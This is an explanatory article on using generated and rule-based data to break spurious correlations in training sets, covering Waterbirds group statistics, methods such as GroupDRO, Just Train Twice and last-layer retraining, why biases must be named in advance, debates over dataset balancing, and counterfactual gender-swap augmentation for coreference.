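# Using generated data to remove spurious correlations from training sets, and the problem of naming the biases in advance

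## What a spurious correlation is and how generated data can break it

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but that developers do not expect to hold where they will use the model. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites two examples. Most photographs labelled "tench" (a freshwater fish) in ImageNet, a large public image collection, show an angler holding the fish, and networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. A feature that ought to decide the label, such as the shape of the fish, is a core feature. A spuriously correlated feature that a trained model relies on is a shortcut. A dataset can contain many spurious correlations, only a few of which a particular model uses as shortcuts.

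Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds appear near water more often than landbirds do, so a classifier that used the scenery would often be right outside the dataset too. This correlation is spurious only because the task is to recognize the bird; if the task were to recognize habitats, the background would be the core feature. If a photographer's signature happened to appear on all the waterbird pictures, however, that correlation would exist only because of how the data was collected. In both cases, the images and labels alone don't determine which feature the task is about, so someone has to specify it.

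### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard example of a spurious correlation comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs annotated by species and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, they placed 95% of each class on the matching background.

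A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four:

| Training images | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The counts in the table above are from the supplement to *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024). Some widely used papers assign the same four numbers to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) both give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. The table agrees with Sagawa and colleagues, who report 56 waterbirds on land as the smallest group, and with *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), which gives waterbirds as 23% of the training images.

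Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*). A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on the other 240, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be zero.

Real networks fall between those extremes. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, trained it further on Waterbirds with ERM, and measured 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. (They weighted the test groups by their share of the training set, which raises the average.) ERM's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on tuning. Liu and colleagues report 72.6%, and Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5% after a wide search over settings. A claimed gain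 over ERM on this dataset therefore means little unless we know which ERM baseline was used.

Four other image benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature. CelebA contains celebrity faces that a model must classify as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious feature, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. MetaShift is a collection of natural photographs grouped by context, most often used to tell cats from dogs when the surroundings correlate with the animal. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a second object in the picture, which both correlate with the type of car (urban or country). Spawrious contains images of dog breeds that a text-to-image model produced, with each breed tied to particular backgrounds.

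### Why ordinary training takes the easy cue

A network can do the task using only the shape of the bird. It can also use the scenery and memorize the exceptions. Both solutions can bring the training loss to zero, so the ERM objective does not favor either one. Which one the network learns depends on how quickly it picks up each feature and how many examples it would still have to memorize after learning that feature.

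Idrissi and colleagues show this in a small artificial problem. Each input has a core feature that always agrees with the class, a spurious feature whose correlation with the class is only 0.8, and 1,200 features of pure noise. They scale the spurious feature to four times the size of the core one, which makes it faster to learn. Although a classifier using only the core feature would misclassify an example with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, ERM relies mainly on the spurious feature and uses the noise to memorize the minority examples.

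Something similar happens with real pictures. The ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% on the worst test group had a worst-group accuracy of 100% on the training set, so it had fitted all 56 waterbirds on land, yet it still failed on many new ones. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains the reliance on background in terms of memorization: a network large enough to fit every training example tends to use the feature that leaves fewer examples to memorize. Using the background leaves 240 examples to memorize in Waterbirds. The network will therefore tend to use the background if more than roughly 240 of the birds are hard to classify by shape.

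The network also learns about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 95% or 100% of the birds stood on the matching background. They tested each model on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Birds on matching background in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
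|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the model that had never seen a bird on a mismatched background recognized about 94% of the birds once the background was removed. It had learned the core feature but gave it too little weight in its last layer. Pretraining on ImageNet presumably helps, but in the same study, networks trained from scratch on synthetic images also kept the core feature recoverable, except where the spurious cue predicted the label perfectly and was far simpler than the core feature.

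The top row is the most relevant to generated data. The experimenters kept the training procedure the same and changed only the pairing of birds and backgrounds, and worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points. They had real birds and the same pasting process that produced the test images, so 91.9% is closer to a ceiling for generated data than to a typical result.

### The arithmetic of balancing

In the original training set, 85.2% of the images with a water background show a waterbird (1,057 of 1,241), against 1.6% of those with a land background (56 of 3,554). The background becomes uninformative when these two shares are equal. One way to get there is to add

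- 3,498 − 184 = 3,314 new landbirds on water, and
- 1,057 − 56 = 1,001 new waterbirds on land.

Each background now has 3,498 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds, so waterbirds make up 23.2% of the images on both, and knowing the background no longer helps to guess the class. The classes are still unequal, with 6,996 landbirds and 2,114 waterbirds. Bringing all four groups up to 3,498 would take 9,197 new images instead of 4,315. Even the smaller addition makes generated images 47% of the enlarged set of 9,110, so a systematic flaw in them would affect nearly half of the training data.

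The new images can reuse birds already in the training set. A counterfactual example is a copy of an example with one chosen feature changed and the rest kept the same as far as possible, and adding such copies to the training set is called counterfactual data augmentation. Copying 1,001 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water onto land backgrounds fills the shortfall of waterbirds on land. Copying 3,314 of the 3,498 landbirds on land onto water backgrounds does the same for landbirds on water. A simpler method is to copy every image once with its background switched, which adds 4,795 images and leaves exactly 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds on each background.

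### What is possible without new images

Several methods attack the same problem with the existing pictures, and they set the standard that generated data has to meet.

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. During training it keeps a weight for each group and raises the weight of groups with high loss, so every training image needs a group label. GroupDRO stops helping when the network fits every training image, because almost no loss is left in any group. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy under standard settings from both GroupDRO and ordinary training on the average loss (ERM). With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%.

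Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels on the training images. Liu and colleagues train an ERM model for a limited number of epochs, collect the training images it gets wrong, and train a final model on a set that repeats those images many times. They expect the early model's mistakes to come disproportionately from the groups that break the correlation. On Waterbirds, the misclassified images included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but only 19.1% of the misclassified images belonged to that group.

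Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), follows from their finding that the core feature is already in the network. They keep the ERM model, discard its last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small set with equally many images from each group. There is also the plain option of subsampling, which throws away images until all groups are as small as the smallest. Kirichenko and colleagues compare the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

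| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | no | yes, for tuning | 86.7% |
| Subsampling | yes | yes, for tuning | 89.1% |
| GroupDRO | yes | yes, for tuning | 91.4% |
| DFR | no | yes, for tuning and retraining | 92.9% |

Every method that improves on ERM here needs group labels at some stage, and a person can supply them only after deciding that the background is the problem. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice for average validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. Idrissi and colleagues tried seven methods on four benchmarks and found that choosing models without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points on average, depending on the method.

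Part of DFR's gain on Waterbirds may come from new minority images in the validation set, which are real rather than generated. That set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, because the benchmark's makers deliberately balanced the validation backgrounds. With the skew of the training data, a validation set of that size would contain about 14. DFR also can't reweight a core feature that is missing from the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer, and they get better results by drawing features from all layers.

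### Why repeating 56 images is different from having new ones

Bringing waterbirds on land up to 1,057 by repetition would require each of the 56 images to appear about 19 times. This would balance the groups as well as adding 1,001 new pictures, but a large network can memorize 56 images, after which further repetitions add little information about waterbirds in general. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports that with larger networks, worst-group error rose under reweighting and fell under subsampling.

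LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw a related collapse when they balanced classes (not groups) by sampling the smaller class more often. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, worst-group accuracy fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the model overfits to the few images or comments that are sampled repeatedly. Accuracy did not collapse on Waterbirds, where the classes are less unequal, and well-timed early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse on the other datasets. Repetition can work with careful tuning. Sagawa and colleagues got 88.0% on Waterbirds by drawing equally from each group, against 63.7% for ERM, but the tuning again relies on validation images with group labels.

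A pretrained network trained on a subsample of only 224 images, 56 from each of four groups, reached 89.1%, which complicates the case for generation. Idrissi and colleagues take such results as a reason to question the advice to "just collect more data". Where group labels exist and every group has at least a few dozen examples, rebalancing the real images is an alternative to generation that works well and takes little compute. Generated images have more to offer where labels are missing or a group has no examples to repeat. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) also argues that repeating the same instances limits the diversity of the training data, while a generator can supply new ones.

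### The pipeline

Methods that use generated data against spurious correlations differ widely in their tools, but most of them go through the same five steps.

1. Specify the bias. A person or a program states which features the generated data should separate from the label. This statement is the bias specification. For Waterbirds it is one line: the background should not predict the type of bird. Luo and colleagues leave the step to a program that clusters the training images and treats the clusters as stand-ins for unlabelled groups.
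2. Generate. Rules, an image generator or a language model produce examples in which the listed features and the label no longer go together.
3. Check. A validator, which may be a person or a model, decides whether each generated example still deserves its label. Suppose that a generator has to move a gull into a forest and turns it into a pigeon on the way. If the validator passes the picture, it is a false accept, and the training set gains a landbird with the label "waterbird".
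4. Train. The simplest choice is ERM on the real and generated examples together. Some pipelines combine this with a method from the table above; Luo and colleagues also generate a balanced set for retraining the last layer, in place of the labelled one that DFR needs.
5. Measure. The usual test is worst-group accuracy on real images with known groups. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of their 91.4% at 1.1 points, so a gap of a point or two between methods is weak evidence.

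The specification limits what a generated dataset can cover, meaning the shortcuts it actually varies independently of the label. In the balanced Waterbirds set, that is only the background. If the waterbirds in the original photographs were also in flight more often than the landbirds, the 1,001 copies on land would be in flight just as often. A model could then rely on wing pose instead of the background, and worst-group accuracy over the four listed groups might not reveal it.

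## Why someone has to say which correlations are spurious

Which correlations are spurious depends on the task, so the formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* takes the set of relevant features as given. In a related result, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that, without further assumptions, no program can identify from inputs and labels alone which features keep the same relationship to the label everywhere.

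### Two explanations for the same data

Their proof starts from an example with two features, which we can picture as the shape and the color of a handwritten digit. Every picture has the label 0 or 1. The shape looks like a 0 or a 1, and the color is red (for 0) or green (for 1). In 10,000 such pictures, the counts would be:

| Pictures | Color agrees with label | Color disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
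| Shape agrees with label | 6,375 | 1,125 | 7,500 |
| Shape disagrees | 2,125 | 375 | 2,500 |
| Total | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

Suppose that half of the pictures came from one source and half from another, and that nobody recorded which. Two different histories produce this table:

- Shape is the core feature. The label follows the shape 75% of the time in both sources. Someone then colored the digits to match the label, 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
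- Color is the core feature. The label follows the color 85% of the time in both sources. The shape matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

In both histories, shape agrees with the label in 75% of pictures on average and color in 85%, and whether one agrees is independent of whether the other does. Both features therefore agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of pictures. The other three combinations of agreement and disagreement also have the same frequencies in both histories, so collecting more pictures from the same mixture would not help distinguish them.

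The two histories imply opposite results on new data, however. Suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time where the model is used. Under the first history, a model that relies on color would be right 10% of the time and one that relies on shape 75%. Under the second, the color model would be right 85% of the time and the shape model 10%.

The first history describes CMNIST, an existing benchmark of colored digits. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset to match the other history and trained the same methods on both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) receives the source of each picture and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every source. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) doesn't receive the sources and infers them from the behavior of an ERM model. Learning from failure (LfF) gives more weight to the examples that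 a deliberately biased model gets wrong.

| Method | Knows the sources | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, color is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method that isn't given the sources fails on one of the two datasets. EIIL assumes that the feature ERM relies on is the spurious one, which is correct in the first dataset and wrong in the second. Just Train Twice also depends on its first model relying on the spurious feature. This assumption can work well on a benchmark like Waterbirds, where the easy cue is the unwanted one, but it amounts to specifying the bias in the algorithm itself.

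The general theorem shows that whenever the spurious features in pooled data of this kind carry information about the label, another process would generate the same data but with some of those features stable. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same symmetry in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled images people should label next. Bird shape and background are both useful for modelling the images, so the images alone give the program no reason to prefer one over the other.

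### What can settle the question

If we know which source each picture came from, we can compare the sources. In the digit example, the core feature is the one that agrees with the label equally often in every source. This only works when the sources differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the typical value of the spurious features shifts between sources. If it doesn't shift at all, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one of the settings they analyze, halving the shift quadruples the number of examples needed, so a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones. They also construct cases in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but, under an assumption about computational hardness, no fast algorithm could. These are worst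 cases and don't show that ordinary datasets are this hard.

A second kind of information is an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues' own method uses such a variable to divide the data into environments. The variable must add no information about the label beyond what the core features provide. Also, for each spurious feature, at least one way of dividing the data by the variable must change how well that feature predicts the label.

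Lin and colleagues tested this on CelebA, with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature, and withheld the gender annotations from their method. With one other facial attribute as the auxiliary variable, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ERM. With seven attributes it reached 67.3%, compared to 75.0% for IRM with the gender annotations. Another experiment shows how the first condition can fail. The task was to identify types of land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region. Location worked better as the auxiliary variable than climate did (66.1% against 62.5%). They attribute this to climate being evidence about land cover in its own right. Choosing the variable therefore requires some knowledge of how it relates to the label. They also show that a division based only on the inputs and labels can violate the first condition, so a program can't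 simply derive the variable from the training set.

A third option is to intervene, using generated data. We could repaint a red digit green and ask whether its label should change. If not, color is not a core feature. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, treats background replacement, watermark removal and similar edits as interventions of this kind. The validator still has to judge whether an edited picture should keep its label. That question is often easier than deciding which features are spurious, but we can't answer it from the training data either.

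Most often, a person names the spurious features. An *invariance test*, for example, changes a property of the input that should not change the prediction. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this property as one that "an analyst believes" to be causally irrelevant to the label. If the analyst is wrong, the test penalizes a model for using real evidence.

### Treating every word as suspect

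One way to avoid listing suspected features in advance would be to treat every simple feature as spurious. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for tasks that require understanding language. It defines a competency problem as one in which all labels are equally likely given any single feature. The word "amazing" often appears in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader also understands it after a negation or in a sarcastic remark. The information about the label should therefore lie in how words combine.

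This gives a test that a program can run on every word. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The three labels are about equally common, so a word that carries no information should appear with each label a third of the time. For a word that occurs *n* times, with a share *p̂* of the occurrences under one label and an expected share *p₀*, the test statistic is

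*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n*).

If a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses and 450 of them are contradictions, the observed share is 0.45 and the expected share is 0.333. The denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 1,000) = 0.0149, so *z* = 0.1167 / 0.0149, or about 7.8. Gardner and colleagues ran the test on all 28,000 words in SNLI and applied a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the significance level of 0.01 to allow for the number of tests. The corrected threshold is a *z* of about 5, well below the 7.8 in this example.

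A high *z* is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but not that it is large. The same share of 45% in 100 hypotheses gives a *z* of 2.5, well below the threshold. With 100,000 occurrences, a share of 34.1% would be enough to exceed it. As a result, the test flags many common words with slight correlations. The two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label in SNLI are "for" and "to", which few people would put on a list of suspected biases.

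Models seem to pick up these slight correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a full sentence.

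They also explain why collecting more data doesn't remove the problem. Suppose there are two labels, and writers discard a fraction *r* of the examples in which a word appears with the label they find less fitting. Among the remaining examples with that word, the other label's share rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *r*). If writers discard a fifth, the share is 55.6% however many examples they write. A larger dataset only makes the deviation easier to detect.

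Gardner and colleagues derive a target rate of label changes for edited examples. Whichever word an editor changes, the correct label should change about half of the time. They compared two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the median rate of label changes per word was 43%, and almost no words in the edited questions showed a significant correlation. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many single-word correlations as the originals. The derivation assumes that edits to different words are independent, which they say human editors can't achieve, so they offer the target as a guideline.

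The approach removes the need to list particular words, but someone still has to decide that the unit is the word and not the phrase or the length of the sentence. Gardner and colleagues call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on the purpose. They accept that the correlation between "amazing" and praise is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately, but object to it when the aim is to build or test a system that understands language.

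### Objections to balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words removes too little. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' criterion. A model can still memorize that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove this shortcut, but longer phrases would raise the same problem.

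Balancing larger combinations of features eventually removes what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the example of the XOR function, whose output is 1 only when two binary inputs differ. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. If the pairs are balanced too, each pair appears equally often with each output and there is nothing left to learn. The same happens in any text dataset once every combination up to the length of the longest document is balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough signal. This extreme case is weak evidence about moderate balancing, which they agree can improve generalization.

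Their other objection applies well before that extreme. When a text leaves something out, readers assume defaults, for instance that a person who receives a gift is happy, or that "the president" means the current one. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, so a strict definition would count them as spurious. A model trained on data from which they had been removed would have no defaults to use when context is missing. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add contexts such as negation and sarcasm to the data, and let models abstain or ask when the text is ambiguous.

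Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the criterion treats different kinds of correlation alike. In his toy example, reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi. If 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticize sushi, and the other two combinations make up 10% each, then 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, and "pizza" would fail Gardner and colleagues' test, as would "delicious". But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves a review's sentiment unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses it. A balanced dataset can also hide which words affect sentiment. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews contain a negation, then neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, although changing either one would flip it.

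Eisenstein concludes that dataset builders should concentrate on features that predict the label in the data but don't affect it according to a plausible causal model of the task. The *z*-statistic can find candidates, but someone who knows the task has to decide which of them are spurious. This seems the most useful reading of the debate for generated data, because the test is easy to run and can flag words that nobody suspected, but it can't determine which of them a generator should vary.

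Some features are hard to classify as either spurious or genuine. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates irrelevant features, such as the name of a film's director, from features that are necessary but not sufficient for the label. The word "not" is necessary in many contradictions, since removing it would change the label, but its presence alone doesn't make a sentence pair contradictory. In datasets such as SNLI, it correlates with contradiction both because it changes the meaning of sentences and because crowdworkers often wrote a contradiction by negating the premise. A pipeline that listed "not" as spurious and deleted it while keeping the old labels would mislabel many examples. It would instead have to generate varied sentences that contain "not" and carry different labels.

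### Naming the bias or naming the core

Someone writing the specification can name the spurious features and have the generator vary them, or name the core feature and have the generator vary everything else. For Waterbirds, the first kind of instruction would be "change the background", and the second would be "keep the bird and change everything else".

Naming the spurious features assumes that each can change without affecting the correct label, and that the list includes every shortcut that matters. The first assumption fails for the word "not", because adding or removing it can change the correct label. People may also overlook a shortcut when they write the list. The generator leaves unlisted features alone, so it preserves both evidence that nobody meant to remove and any shortcuts missing from the list.

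Someone who names the core doesn't have to foresee which watermarks, second objects or backgrounds might correlate with a label. As Alavi notes, a model whose predictions don't change under a complete set of valid edits depends on the core alone. The approach assumes that the core can be separated from the rest and is sufficient for the task. Cutting out the bird removes the scenery but keeps the bird's pose, so a model can still learn a shortcut from what is inside the outline.

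The second assumption fails when the background is real evidence. Background is the standard spurious feature in Waterbirds, but *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) describes how it helps in iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras with 182 classes, mostly animal species. The animals are often blurred, partly hidden or camouflaged, so their appearance is sometimes not enough to identify them, and the habitat narrows down the possibilities. This correlation should also hold at new cameras, because wild animals stay in their habitats. Kenyan species, for example, are unlikely to appear in Guatemala. In the paper's experiments, training a model to recognize animals even in the wrong habitat lowered its accuracy at new camera locations.

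In the digit example, if shape is the core feature, a model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time, and one that uses color is right 85% of the time as long as the coloring stays the same. The shape model is 10 points less accurate now, but it would be 65 points more accurate if color's agreement with the label fell to 10%. Whether giving up color is worthwhile depends on how likely that change is, which only someone who knows where the model will be used can estimate.

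A more detailed specification divides the surroundings into parts to keep and parts to vary. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (2025) does this for several datasets. For recordings of bird calls, it keeps the habitat sounds and varies the microphone noise. For tissue slides from different hospitals, it keeps the tumor density and varies the stain color. This avoids the main weakness of naming only the core, but it requires more expert knowledge than the simpler approaches because someone has to judge each part.

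### Where the lists come from

Researchers rarely derive their lists from a causal model. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 65 papers closely at the start of their literature survey and found very few that used a formal causal definition. They identify four other reasons researchers call a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it doesn't generalize to new data, a human wouldn't use it, or using it would cause social or ethical harm. These reasons can conflict. The link between habitat and species generalizes, and a naturalist would use it, but someone who wants a model to recognize animals by their bodies would call it irrelevant.

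Developers usually list social categories such as race and gender because correlations with them can cause harm. Discrimination law covers many of these attributes, so developers have a starting point that doesn't depend on the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue against balancing in general but make an exception for such correlations. A model that links professions to genders may reflect a real pattern in its training text, but they want to discourage it from using the pattern as a default, particularly in machine translation and automated financial decisions. They add that balancing is still an incomplete remedy in these cases, for the same reasons as elsewhere.

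Other lists come from annotators' known habits. Besides negation, Schwartz and Stanovsky mention an earlier finding that "cat" and "sleeping" correlate with contradiction in SNLI. Instructions can cause such habits by priming crowdworkers to use particular phrases. The resulting correlations are specific to a dataset, and people usually discover them only after a model has exploited them.

Many projects take their biases from earlier papers and those papers' benchmarks. This makes results comparable, but it also carries over a judgement that someone made for a different purpose. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that MultiNLI, a sentence-pair dataset similar to SNLI, fails all three of the paper's criteria for a spurious-correlation benchmark, and notes that its creators never intended it as one. Even when two papers list the same bias, they may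 measure different things. Joshi and colleagues tested a model on sentence pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The model scored 56.2% on HANS, a test set built for this bias, and 93.6% on similar pairs from MultiNLI. They suggest that HANS also requires grammatical knowledge that the model's training data rarely calls for.

Whoever lists the features also has to choose which values each can take, and most benchmarks use two. Waterbirds reduces ocean, lake, bamboo and broadleaf forest to "water" and "land". CelebA records gender as a single yes-or-no attribute, which annotators assigned by looking at the photograph. Combined with two hair labels, this gives four groups, and worst-group accuracy compares only those four. People who fit neither value are counted under one of them or left out, and averaging hides differences among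 people with the same value. If a model failed on every member of a subgroup that made up 2% of its group, the group's accuracy would fall by at most two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. The choice of values also limits the generated data, since a program that swaps "he" and "she" never produces a sentence about a person called "they".

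## Data made by rules: word swaps, templates, pasted backgrounds and rendered scenes

The simplest way to carry out a bias specification is to write a program that makes every change by a fixed rule. It can swap one word for another, fill the slots of a sentence template, paste an animal onto a new background or render a three-dimensional scene. The programmer decides in advance how each change affects the label, so nobody has to label the new examples, and it is easy to make thousands of them. But the program varies only what the programmer thought to include, and its output often looks or sounds unnatural. The best-known experiments on text date from 2018 to 2020 and used models much smaller than today's, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The flaws they revealed in rule-made data, however, don't depend on model size.

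### Swapping gendered words

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, such as "the doctor" and "she" in "The doctor ran because she was late". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) examined OntoNotes, a standard training collection for this task, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Over 80% of the people OntoNotes refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. A system trained on it can therefore learn to use gender as a shortcut when linking pronouns to occupations.

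To break this correlation, they made a second copy of the collection with the genders reversed:

1. Replace names with codes, using the same code for the same name throughout a document.
2. Show crowdworkers phrases from the collection and ask them to rewrite each gendered phrase for the opposite gender.
3. Compare the phrases before and after to extract rules, such as "she" to "he" and "mother" to "father". Where workers changed a word in several ways, keep the most frequent change.
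4. Apply the rules to every matching word and train on both copies.

The program changes "John went to his house" to "E1 went to her house" and leaves the annotation that links the pronoun to the person unchanged. Because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his", the program looks up the part of speech of each "her" before replacing it. For example, "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him".

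Zhao and colleagues tested the result on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences they wrote about people in 40 occupations. In a sentence like "The carpenter phoned the nurse because he needed a bandage", the pronoun refers to the carpenter and matches the stereotype for that job. Changing "he" to "she" removes the match but not the correct answer. The table shows a neural system's F1 scores on sentences of this kind, where grammar alone doesn't settle the answer. F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

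| Training | WinoBias, stereotypical | WinoBias, anti-stereotypical | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 76.0 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Names replaced | 73.5 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| Names replaced, swapped copy added | 65.1 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| The same, with debiased word vectors | 63.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |

Swapping reduced the gap from 26.6 points to 5.9. Most of the remaining gap disappeared only when the researchers also replaced the system's word vectors. These are numerical representations of words learned from other text, and they carry their own gender associations, which balancing the training set doesn't remove. The average of the two WinoBias scores barely moved, because the system lost about as much on the stereotypical sentences as it gained on the others. It seems to have stopped using the stereotype without getting better at working out which person a pronoun refers to.

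Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, developed a similar method independently and introduced the term counterfactual data augmentation. For a training set *D* of inputs *x* with labels *y*, and a rule *c* that changes the input, the augmented set is

*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}.

The method keeps the label *y* the same by definition, so it depends on the assumption that the swap rule *c* changes nothing relevant to the label. The rule uses a hand-picked list of word pairs. Most are straightforward, such as "actor" and "actress", but the list also pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses". Those swaps change the person's job as well as their gender.

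Lu and colleagues measured bias by inserting occupations into simple sentences, swapping the pronoun and recording how much the model's score changed. In one coreference system, augmentation reduced this measure by 66% and left accuracy about the same. In a language model, a naive version that swapped every listed word reduced it by 85%, and a more careful version that respected grammar and names reduced it by 46%. The measure favors the naive version because it uses the same naive swap as the training data. Lu and colleagues expected that version to remove the measured bias completely, so its result is little evidence of its effect on other forms of gender bias.

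### Names, meaning and grammatical gender

Naive swapping turns "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues' careful version avoids this by leaving gendered words alone when they refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that this exception can strengthen the bias. If a text about Tom calls him a "successful and powerful executive", the original and the copy both keep "he", so the association appears twice in the training data. Replacing names with codes, as Zhao and colleagues did, avoids the duplication. But *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real text contains names, so the correlations attached to them are still there when people use the system.

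Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swapped names. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by both frequency and how exclusively one gender uses them. Matching on frequency alone might have paired "Taylor" with "John", so a male Taylor would have become another man. Matching on gender alone might have paired "James" with the much rarer "Sybil", which would then have appeared mostly in passages originally about men and become a new cue for them. They also swapped each document with a 50% chance instead of keeping both the original and a swapped copy, because duplication gives a corpus unnatural statistics, with nearly every word occurring an even number of times.

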